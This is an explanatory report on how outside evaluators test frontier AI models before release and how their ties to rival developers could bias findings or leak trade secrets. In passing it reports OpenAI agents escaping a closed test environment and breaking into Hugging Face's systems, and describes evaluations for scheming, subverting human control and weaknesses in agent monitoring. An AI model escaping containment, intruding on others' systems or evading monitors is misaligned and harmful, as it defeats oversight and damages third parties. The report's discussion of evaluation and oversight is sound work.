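# Confidential testing of AI models by evaluators with ties to competing developers

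## Who tests AI models before release, and why their ties matter

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model, or the safeguards around it, before the model's public release. Developers run many of these tests themselves. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, also bring in evaluators, who are people or organisations from outside the company.

Evaluators see information that a developer's competitors would pay for, and they tend to have some connection with those competitors. They may have worked for one, own shares in one, depend on its money or hope for a job there. The developer's secrets could therefore reach a rival, and the evaluator's findings could be biased towards whichever company it has reason to favour. Both worries have grown in 2026 because evaluators have moved from querying models over the internet to working in the developers'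 offices.

### What an evaluation involves

Much of the testing looks for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the British government's AI Security Institute tests models. In the cheapest method, which is automated, staff put many questions to the model, and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a task to finish on its own, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find something hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only, for example, a search engine. The institute did not plan to run every test on every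 model. A quick automated round takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and a worrying or surprising result leads to manual work, which can take several weeks.

Besides tests run by outside evaluators, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes methodology reviews, in which outsiders check how the company did its own testing, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on realistic work and score how much it helps. For GPT-5, outside teams examined the model's hacking skill, its usefulness in planning laboratory work and its tendency to scheme, which means to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. They worked with checkpoints, the saved versions of a model still in development. Some teams had versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it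 answers.

The evaluator gives its findings to the developer, which often publishes a summary in the system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Sometimes the evaluator publishes a longer account after the developer has reviewed it for confidentiality and accuracy. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, and describes an evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. The findings still matter commercially, since OpenAI uses them in deciding whether and how to release a model. The institute's first argument for outside testing, that an independent body can check a company's claims free of conflicts of interest, depends on how independent the evaluator is.

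### The evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, observed in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can test unreleased AI models rigorously and securely. The most prominent is probably METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies how much AI systems can do without human help. It began as part of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. In June 2026 METR published a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and in September it published one of Claude Opus 5.5, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

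Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming by AI models. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies how models behave and builds tools to do so. Goodfire, a company with outside investors, works on interpretability, the attempt to determine what a model is doing from its internal workings. Anthropic also uses the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

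Governments test models too. The AI Security Institute has built up its team since November 2023 and can draw on national-security expertise that private groups lack. Its American counterpart is the federal centre CAISSI, formerly CAISI. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Lawmakers are also adding to the demand for private evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, and that an Illinois law of 2026 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

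### From remote testing to desks inside the company

Until 2026, evaluators normally tested a nearly finished model remotely, through an interface much like the one paying customers use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. These risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and outside evaluators cannot inspect the monitoring or procedures through such an interface.

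The alternative is an embedded assessment, in which outside staff work with a developer's internal systems, documents and employees, usually on site. In the first, in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

An accident in July prompted the next visit. OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the agents had behaved. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the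 analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and on 12 September Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which gathered more than 100 signatures. It asked, among other things, that frontier companies not own or govern the organisations they let in. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

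By then METR was already back at Anthropic, this time to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work from 12 August to 29 October, conducted about fifteen staff interviews, and had access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount.

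On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

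It is doubtful that this honours Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Even so, the assessors will see unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems, far more than a remote tester sees.

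### Why ties are common

Few people have the skills to test AI models, and most of them acquired those skills at a handful of companies. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them with further training. It asked outsiders only to review its experiments, because running them took infrastructure and expertise that, according to OpenAI, are not commonly available outside the major laboratories. Someone able to check such work has quite likely done it for a living. For instance, MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) records that Miles Brundage, who leads the auditing body AVERI, previously led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams.

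Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators' rules on conflicts of interest, describes further cases in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce study of how several models, including GPT-4o, handle mental health. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic this autumn was in talks with Anthropic about a job. These examples show that ties exist and that the rules let some of them go unreported, but they are not evidence that anyone distorted a result.

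All three are own ties, meaning links to the developer under test. A rival tie is a link to one of that developer's competitors. The same link can be either, depending on which developer the person is evaluating. Cunningham's years at OpenAI are an own tie when he evaluates OpenAI but would be a rival tie if he evaluated Anthropic.

Funding can also tie evaluators to developers. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, but some decline. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. Organisations that decline developers' fees have to raise large sums elsewhere. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donations on that scale often come from people with ties to the industry, because many of those with the wealth and interest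 to give have made money from AI. Bak-Coleman argues that the members of the AI Evaluator Forum are substantially tied to AI companies through billionaires and their charitable foundations, and that the forum's standard, AEF-1, leaves donors' stakes in those companies undisclosed.

Goodfire has the most complicated ties. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and Goodfire now has an agreement to work inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic still holds its shares or has any control over Goodfire.

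METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the disclosure and argues that under the rules for financial auditors METR would probably have to stand aside. That may be how the auditing rules would apply, but AI evaluation lacks accountancy's large supply of qualified people with no connection to the client.

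### Leaking and favouring

Ties of this kind can let a developer's confidential information leak to a competitor. They can also lead an evaluator to overstate or understate a model's risks to some company's advantage. These two problems are easy to confuse because a single tie can lead to both, but each can happen without the other.

Suppose Ines evaluates a new model for Developer A and writes an accurate report. While reading the training records, she learns that A spent eight months on a promising technique before giving it up. A year later she joins Developer B, where a colleague proposes the same technique, and Ines steers the team towards something else. She took no files with her and may not even remember where her hunch came from, but what she learned from A's records has saved B eight months of work.

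Karl, by contrast, keeps everything he learns confidential. He owns shares in B, and he is testing whether A's model can carry out a cyberattack. The model scores just below the level at which A has promised to delay the release. Karl feels that the score must be too low, so he gives the model better tools and more attempts until it reaches that level. He would have accepted the first score if the model had been B's. Everything in his report is true, and A postpones its launch by two months.

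Karl's behaviour would be hard to detect because honest evaluators make the same kind of choice all the time. The AI Security Institute lists two related open questions: how much effort to spend on drawing out each model's abilities when time is short, and how that affects comparisons between models. METR's autumn work shows how much such choices can change a result. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR disclosed that range, and nothing suggests that it chose its figure to please anyone, but an evaluator who wanted to do so could have chosen from a wide range of defensible figures.

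Leaks are a concern because the same few evaluators serve competing companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR, an organisation of modest size, therefore held confidential material from four direct rivals at the same time.

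A safeguard against one harm may do nothing about the other. A ban on owning shares, for example, would have stopped Karl but made no difference to Ines. Some safeguards even conflict. Before METR published its findings on Anthropic in November, Anthropic used its contractual right to redact the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk and to indicate where they rested on missing evidence. The redactions keep Anthropic's methods from its competitors, but they also keep readers from seeing the evidence they would need to check whether METR judged it fairly.

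## What counts as a tie to a competitor, and which way it pushes

Karl, who tested Developer A's model while he owned shares in Developer B, had a conflict of interest from the day he accepted the work. That follows from the standard definition, which comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The US Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) revised this to a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or actions. Universities use the same idea. Under MIT's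 *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025), it is enough that financial or other personal considerations "have the potential to compromise" a researcher's judgment.

An evaluator's primary interest is an accurate account of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The secondary interests are ordinary ones, such as a salary, savings, a career, friends and the survival of one's organisation. Thompson saw nothing wrong with having them. They become a problem when they influence the evaluator's judgment more than they should. Saying that an evaluator has a conflict of interest therefore describes their situation and does not in itself accuse them of wrongdoing.

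Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson judged by how likely the secondary interest is to sway the judgment and how much harm would follow. The likelihood rises with the size of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the professional has. Evaluators have a lot of discretion, as the range of defensible figures in METR's autumn assessment showed, so even a modest interest could affect their judgment. The harm is greater when nobody else can check the judgment, for instance because the developer has redacted the evidence.

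### Bias, appearance and misconduct

Bias is an actual distortion in a finding or in the way an evaluator reached it. Karl's began when he refused to accept a score that he would have accepted for B's model. Another shareholder might have accepted the score, and would then have had a conflict of interest but no bias. Bias can also occur without a conflict. An evaluator who has no ties, but is convinced that AI is about to cause a catastrophe, may overstate the danger of every model she tests. No rule about shares or jobs would apply to her, though her error would affect A and B alike.

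Rules focus on ties because ties are easier to prove than bias. Karl's broker has a record of his shares, but proving that his report is biased would require knowing what someone without the shares would have found.

An appearance of bias exists when outsiders would have reason to doubt a finding. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test METR applies to its own work. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflicts on the team and how the people concerned contributed, then ask whether a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" who read all of it would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman goes further, arguing that independence is ultimately a matter of how a reasonable observer would perceive the evaluator. That can't be quite right, because if Karl keeps his shares secret, nobody sees anything wrong, yet he has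 a conflict of interest and may well be biased. METR's test avoids this problem by assuming a fully informed reader, but METR's own staff judge how that reader would react.

Some organisations define conflicts broadly. The *Conflict of Interest Policy* for staff at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, covers "actual, potential, or perceived" conflicts. The word "potential" adds little to the Institute of Medicine's definition, under which the risk itself is the conflict.

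Misconduct is a breach of the evaluator's duties, such as inventing a result, hiding a tie that the rules require people to disclose, or handing one developer's secrets to another. Karl honestly felt that the score was too low, so his bias was probably not misconduct, though concealing his shares might have been.

### Who counts as a competitor

Rules for evaluators tend to focus first on ties to the company being tested. Anthropic, for example, asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they are evaluating and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Someone with a large holding of OpenAI shares could meet both conditions while assessing Anthropic. Bak-Coleman finds a similar gap in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. AEF-1 bars the company being tested from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid control by a competitor, although the evaluator would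 have to disclose any stake the competitor held in it.

Medicine already has a definition of a tie to a competitor. Bak-Coleman notes that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a guideline panellist's relationship with a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one the guideline addresses, and that such a tie affects the panellist's right to vote.

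For AI, the equivalent question is whether two developers' models compete for the same users, and frontier developers' models nearly always do. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* names the main frontier developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. It also covers affiliated bodies under substantially the same control, such as the OpenAI Foundation. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic while building models that compete with Anthropic's, so an evaluator who owns Google shares has a financial tie to both Anthropic and a competitor when she tests an Anthropic model.

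### How each kind of tie pushes

Leniency here means understating a model's risks, and harshness means overstating them. These are the usual directions:

| Tie | Testing the company one has the tie to | Testing that company's competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Lenient | Harsh, but more weakly; lenient if bad news would hurt the whole industry |
| Present job | Lenient | Harsh |
| Past job | Usually lenient; harsh after a bitter departure | Usually harsh; lenient after a bitter departure |
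| Job in prospect | Lenient | Weakly harsh |
| Consulting | Lenient, above all towards one's own work | Weakly harsh |
| Funding of the evaluator's organisation | Lenient | Harsh |
| Family and close friends | As their own interests would push | As their own interests would push |
| Dependence on future access | Lenient | Often lenient as well |

With shares, the push towards harshness is normally the weaker one, because customers who leave A spread across several competitors and some stop buying. It can even reverse when a finding damages both companies. If an evaluator finds that A's monitoring missed a model's attempts to escape, investors may expect B's monitoring to have the same flaw, or governments may restrict both companies, and then a shareholder in B loses money too.

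A current employee of B has more at stake in B than most shareholders do, and few people would accept one as an independent evaluator of A. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic considered a similar arrangement. According to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, they nearly agreed to test each other's models. In such an exchange, each company has a commercial reason to judge the other's model harshly, but also a reason to be lenient, because the other company will be reporting on its model in return.

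Former employees are harder to predict. Many keep friends at the old company, and some keep shares. They may also regard its way of working as normal and mark down a competitor for doing things differently. These effects presumably fade, which is why journals set a period for disclosure. The journal PNAS uses 48 months, as Bak-Coleman points out. The AEF-1 question on employment covers only staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors.

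A job the evaluator hopes to get can matter more than one she has left, because she can still affect whether she gets it. If she hopes to join A, the developer she is testing, she will hesitate to embarrass it, though she may also think that finding a serious flaw is the best way to show her skill. If she is testing A but hopes to join B, a harsh report may do little for her. B has more reason to want her for what she has learned about A. Patent offices have a similar problem with examiners who later join applicants.

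Consultants usually have less at stake than employees, but they can end up judging their own work. One co-author of Transluce's mental-health study had earlier advised OpenAI on persuasion risks as a consultant, according to Bak-Coleman. OpenAI lists that person as a contributor to the system card for GPT-4o, one of the models in the study. The two pieces of work concerned different risks, and nothing suggests that the overlap affected the results. Still, people tend to be lenient toward things they helped make, whether or not money is involved.

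Funding affects everyone in an organisation, including staff who own no shares and aren't looking for another job. Fees from the company being tested are the clearest case, and evaluators disagree about them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as people in established industries are. METR takes no fees from developers and also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies.

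Bak-Coleman doubts that a charity cuts off the influence when a billionaire with a stake in an AI company uses it to fund an evaluator. The charity probably weakens the influence, since its staff choose the grants and the evaluator may not know what the donor owns. But an evaluator who does know can work out which companies the donor would not want to see harmed.

A spouse's shares in a competitor or a sister's job there push an evaluator in the same direction as the evaluator's own would. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

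Unlike the other ties, dependence on future access gives an evaluator reason to be lenient to the company whose model it is testing, because it has nothing to evaluate if AI companies shut it out. A harsh report also won't necessarily please a competitor, whose managers may wonder what the evaluator would write about them.

METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report* that such considerations had affected its work. According to a reader's comment summarising the relevant footnote, companies could leave the process silently at any time, METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and it refrained from some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it stands by its conclusions. Some groups depend less on these relationships. Buck, a LessWrong forum user who works at Redwood Research, which investigated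 OpenAI with METR, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" for Redwood but would not threaten its existence.

### When shareholdings cancel out

Because share prices are numbers, one can calculate the push they give. Suppose that a harsh finding on A lowers A's value by 2% and raises B's by 0.5%. Nadia, who is testing A's model, owns *a* dollars of shares in A and *b* dollars in B. If she reports the harsh finding, her gain is

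gain = 0.005*b* − 0.02*a*

A negative result gives her a reason to be lenient, and a positive one gives her a reason to be harsh.

| Shares in A | Shares in B | Nadia's gain from a harsh finding on A |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | none | −$2,000 |
| none | $400,000 | +$2,000 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | −$1,500 |
| $100,000 | $400,000 | $0 |

The two effects cancel whenever she owns four times as much of B as of A. With $100,000 in A and $400,000 in B, she loses $2,000 on one holding and gains $2,000 on the other, so she has no financial reason to slant her report on A either way.

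This balance is fragile. It depends on the two percentages, which nobody knows in advance and which differ from one finding to the next. If the finding alarms investors about the whole industry and B falls by 0.5% instead of rising, Nadia loses $4,000. If A's shares double before she reports, her holding in A is worth $200,000 and a harsh finding loses her $2,000. The balance also holds only while she is testing A. If she tests B's model next with the same portfolio, and a harsh finding lowers B by 2% and raises A by 0.5%, she makes $500 on her original $100,000 of A and loses $8,000 on B. That net loss of $7,500 gives her a strong reason to be lenient to B.

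The calculation also leaves out everything except shares. If a favorable report raised Nadia's chance of getting a job by one percentage point, and the job paid $300,000 a year more than her present one, her expected gain would be $3,000 in the first year alone, which is more than the calculation gives for either side of her balanced portfolio.

Above all, the balance doesn't remove the incentive to leak. Nadia might learn of a training method at A that, if leaked to B, would raise B's value by 1% and lower A's by 1% because A would lose its advantage. She would gain $4,000 on her shares in B and lose $1,000 on those in A, so leaking the method would earn her $3,000 even though she has no financial incentive to distort her findings. She could also profit without telling anyone, by selling her shares in A the day before the harsh report comes out. She would then avoid the $2,000 loss on A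 and still gain $2,000 on B.

Such trading becomes easier once a developer lists its shares on a stock exchange. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that when METR published its November assessment, Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever.

### Goodfire, Transluce and METR

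Real ties are less clear-cut than Nadia's. The three below are actual or possible conflicts of interest, and none comes with evidence of bias or misconduct.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI, in a 2025 funding round led by the venture firm Menlo Ventures. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability "among the best bets" for making AI systems understandable and steerable. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*, this was Anthropic's first investment in another start-up. Goodfire later raised a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* does not name Anthropic among the investors, but its list ends with "and others", and Anthropic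 could have kept its earlier shares without buying more.

If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, that tie would give Goodfire only a weak push to be harsh on OpenAI. The stake would not give Goodfire any share of Anthropic, so Goodfire would gain nothing from a rise in Anthropic's value. Anthropic would gain if Goodfire prospered, which depends partly on keeping clients such as OpenAI content. To get a harsh report, Anthropic would have to act against its interest as a shareholder and have enough influence over Goodfire to succeed. The more realistic concern is that information could reach Anthropic, because investors in start-ups often have a right to be told about the business. OpenAI would want to know exactly what Goodfire tells its shareholders.

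Goodfire's tie to OpenAI pushes the other way. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes repeated conversations between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, after the summer's security breaches. The price under consideration was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in its $150 million round. A companion article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, refers to "a possible acquisition or partnership" and to Altman's interest in the work of a Goodfire researcher who had once worked at OpenAI. Goodfire reportedly declined to sell, but OpenAI could make another offer, and Goodfire has some reason not to offend OpenAI if it might one day want to accept. If Anthropic still held shares in Goodfire, it would have profited from the sale to its own competitor.

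Leniency would do less damage here than in most evaluations, because Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who want to find their models' faults. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. For the same reason, the public should not treat it as much of an independent check.

Transluce's ties to developers come through donations. In 2025, it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These gifts were all unrestricted, and no developer donated as an organisation. The figures include only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so someone who left Anthropic in January with valuable shares and donated in February would not be counted.

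Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, so the larger share is a rival tie and the smaller one an own tie. Subtracting 6 from 32 doesn't show that Transluce leans against OpenAI. The money would push that way only if the donors wanted OpenAI embarrassed and Transluce expected their gifts to depend on it. People who give unrestricted money to a laboratory that studies AI oversight more plausibly want that oversight to be sound. The same donations are more troubling when Transluce tests an Anthropic model, because donors may take criticism of their own work personally. They may also matter more in future, since a public offering would probably make it easier for Anthropic's employees to sell shares and donate the proceeds.

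Access probably influences Transluce's work at OpenAI more than donations do. During the six-week pilot, OpenAI decides on each request for further access. The two organisations also plan a more complete assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing about OpenAI while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the next stage, which gives it a reason to be lenient. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest, but screening individuals does not remove a tie that the whole organisation has.

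One member of METR's autumn team at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. According to Bak-Coleman, who links to METR's own disclosures, METR answered "No" to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment. The answer was accurate, because job talks are not employment.

The prospect of a job at the company being tested should push an evaluator towards leniency, but it is hard to say whether a high or a low figure would have favoured Anthropic in an assessment of how fast its models were improving. Chan and Huamani report that, during the assessment, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. A high figure supported his warning and advertised Anthropic's technical strength shortly before its planned share offering, but it could equally make the company look reckless.

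An evaluator who moves from METR to Anthropic could leak other developers' secrets if they had also worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which involved confidential material from Google, Meta and OpenAI. They would arrive knowing things about three of Anthropic's competitors. Bringing Anthropic's own secrets would harm nobody, since Anthropic already has them.

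## What developers need to keep secret, and how it can leak

An evaluator who joins a competitor may still use her general skills, but not the trade secrets of developers whose models she has tested. The two can be hard to tell apart. Secrets can also leak without an evaluator changing jobs.

### The legal definition

In American federal law, section 1839 of title 18 of the United States Code, *Definitions* (2021), defines a trade secret. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, including methods, designs and code, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also derive "independent economic value, actual or potential, from not being generally known" to people who could profit from it and could not readily find it out by proper means. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful, so a competitor that works out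 a method by itself has not misappropriated a trade secret.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) defines a trade secret in nearly the same way, with three conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that let evaluators in without a confidentiality agreement might therefore struggle to show that it had a trade secret. Once there is an agreement, an evaluator who discloses or uses the secret without consent breaks the law in both places.

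An evaluator can leak a secret without copying anything. Under *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, facts an employee has memorised may be trade secrets, but the personal skills, talents or abilities she develops at work are not. The EU directive's definition of a trade secret also excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their jobs.

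The law is much better at deterring people from copying files than from using what they remember. Ines, who steered Developer B away from a technique that had failed at Developer A, probably used a trade secret, since A had kept the failure to itself and knowing about it saved B eight months. If her time at A had also made her better at designing experiments, she could use that skill at B. But Ines may not know whether her hunch came from the secret or the skill, and a court would find it even harder to tell. Before a court could consider the question, A would have to learn what had happened, and B's decision not to try a technique leaves little trace.

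### What a competitor could use

Developers have at least five kinds of information that fit the definitions. The times below are rough estimates for a competitor with plenty of computing power.

| Secret | What a competitor could do with it | How soon | Could someone carry it in memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model, or train its own models on the answers | Days | No |
| Training methods | Copy what worked and skip what failed | Weeks to months, often at the next training run | Often |
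| Training data | Train on it, or copy the choice of sources | Weeks to months | Not the data, but often the sources and proportions |
| Unreleased capability results | Change its research priorities or the timing of a launch | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Release plans | Launch first, or prepare a reply | Hours to days | Yes |

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. They are the most complete secret a developer has, because anyone who has them has the model. There are far too many for anyone to memorise, so they can leak only if someone copies them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, they are no longer secret.

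Training data can be a trade secret even when every document in it is public. The Ninth Circuit's instruction covers new combinations of public information, and the EU directive protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of components that people may know individually.

Capability results and release plans lose most of their value on launch day. After that, anyone can test the product, which is a lawful way to learn about it under the directive. A result from a version without the usual safeguards may stay secret longer because the public never gets that version.

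Training methods are the hardest to protect. A method that took a large team a year to find may fit in one sentence and stay useful through several generations of models. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators on site are likely to come across more sensitive information than remote testers, sometimes by accident. For example, someone sent to check A's monitoring might overhear two engineers discussing why the last training run went so well.

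### Theft, talk and changes of ownership

Theft of the weights would do the most damage. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists model theft, tampering and the covert removal of data among the dangers of remote evaluation, and recommends several layers of technical, physical and legal protection. The simplest protection is structured access, under which the evaluator works with the model through defined and logged channels and never receives a copy. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas of a computer, can add further protection.

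Even an honest evaluator's systems can be broken into. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* drew on confidential material from four competing developers, so a single intruder might have reached all four developers' secrets. Tlaie and Farrell count national governments among the likely attackers, and a small non-profit cannot expect to keep out a determined government. It can limit what an intruder could steal by keeping as little as possible on its own machines and deleting what it no longer needs.

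Working at the developer's offices helps with both problems. Charnock and colleagues argue that a developer can apply stronger physical controls there than it could to a remote evaluator, and can limit what people take off site. However, evaluators also see and hear more on site. Embedded assessments therefore make files safer but increase the amount of secret information that evaluators remember, which locks and encryption cannot protect.

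Evaluators can reveal what they remember in conversation, and some METR staff share a building with employees of AI companies and socialize with them. Confidentiality agreements help, as does telling each evaluator only what their part of the work requires. Information can also leak more subtly during the evaluation itself. If an evaluator has just seen an unusual technique at one company and asks another company's engineers whether they have tried it, those engineers learn that it may be worth trying. Writing the questions before visiting either company would prevent this, but it would also prevent evaluators from using what they learned at one company to find dangers at the next, which is one of the best reasons to have them visit several.

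When an evaluator takes a job at a competitor, a cooling-off period can delay the move until release plans and test results are out of date. The period would have to be much longer to protect a good training method. Trade-secret law does little to stop the move itself, since the EU directive offers no ground for restricting employees' mobility.

A whole organisation can move to a competitor too. Scale AI sold developers human-written examples and ratings for training models. It also ranked its customers' models on private tests, a conflict of interest that Bansal and Maini (2024) pointed out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties with it. OpenAI also wound down its work with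 Scale, though it said it had started doing so before the deal.

These customers had reason for concern even without proof of a leak, because the training data a developer orders shows what it is trying to improve, and Meta now owned almost half of the company that held those orders. A competitor could also buy a large stake in an evaluator that already holds its clients' secrets. Developers can guard against this with a contract that, in the event of such a purchase, ends the evaluator's access and requires it to delete their material, although its staff would still remember what they had learned.

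Published reports can also reveal secrets through details that look harmless on their own. Suppose a report on A states in one place that the evaluators read 30,000 training transcripts and in another that these were 2% of the total. B can then work out that A's training run produced 1.5 million transcripts and estimate how much A spent on it. Rounding the figures or leaving one out would hide this. The developer reviews the report before publication partly to catch such leaks, because it is the most likely to notice them.

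### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators get much of their information from the developer's staff, who may be unsure how much they are allowed to share. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures, and later described a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not publicly connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in.

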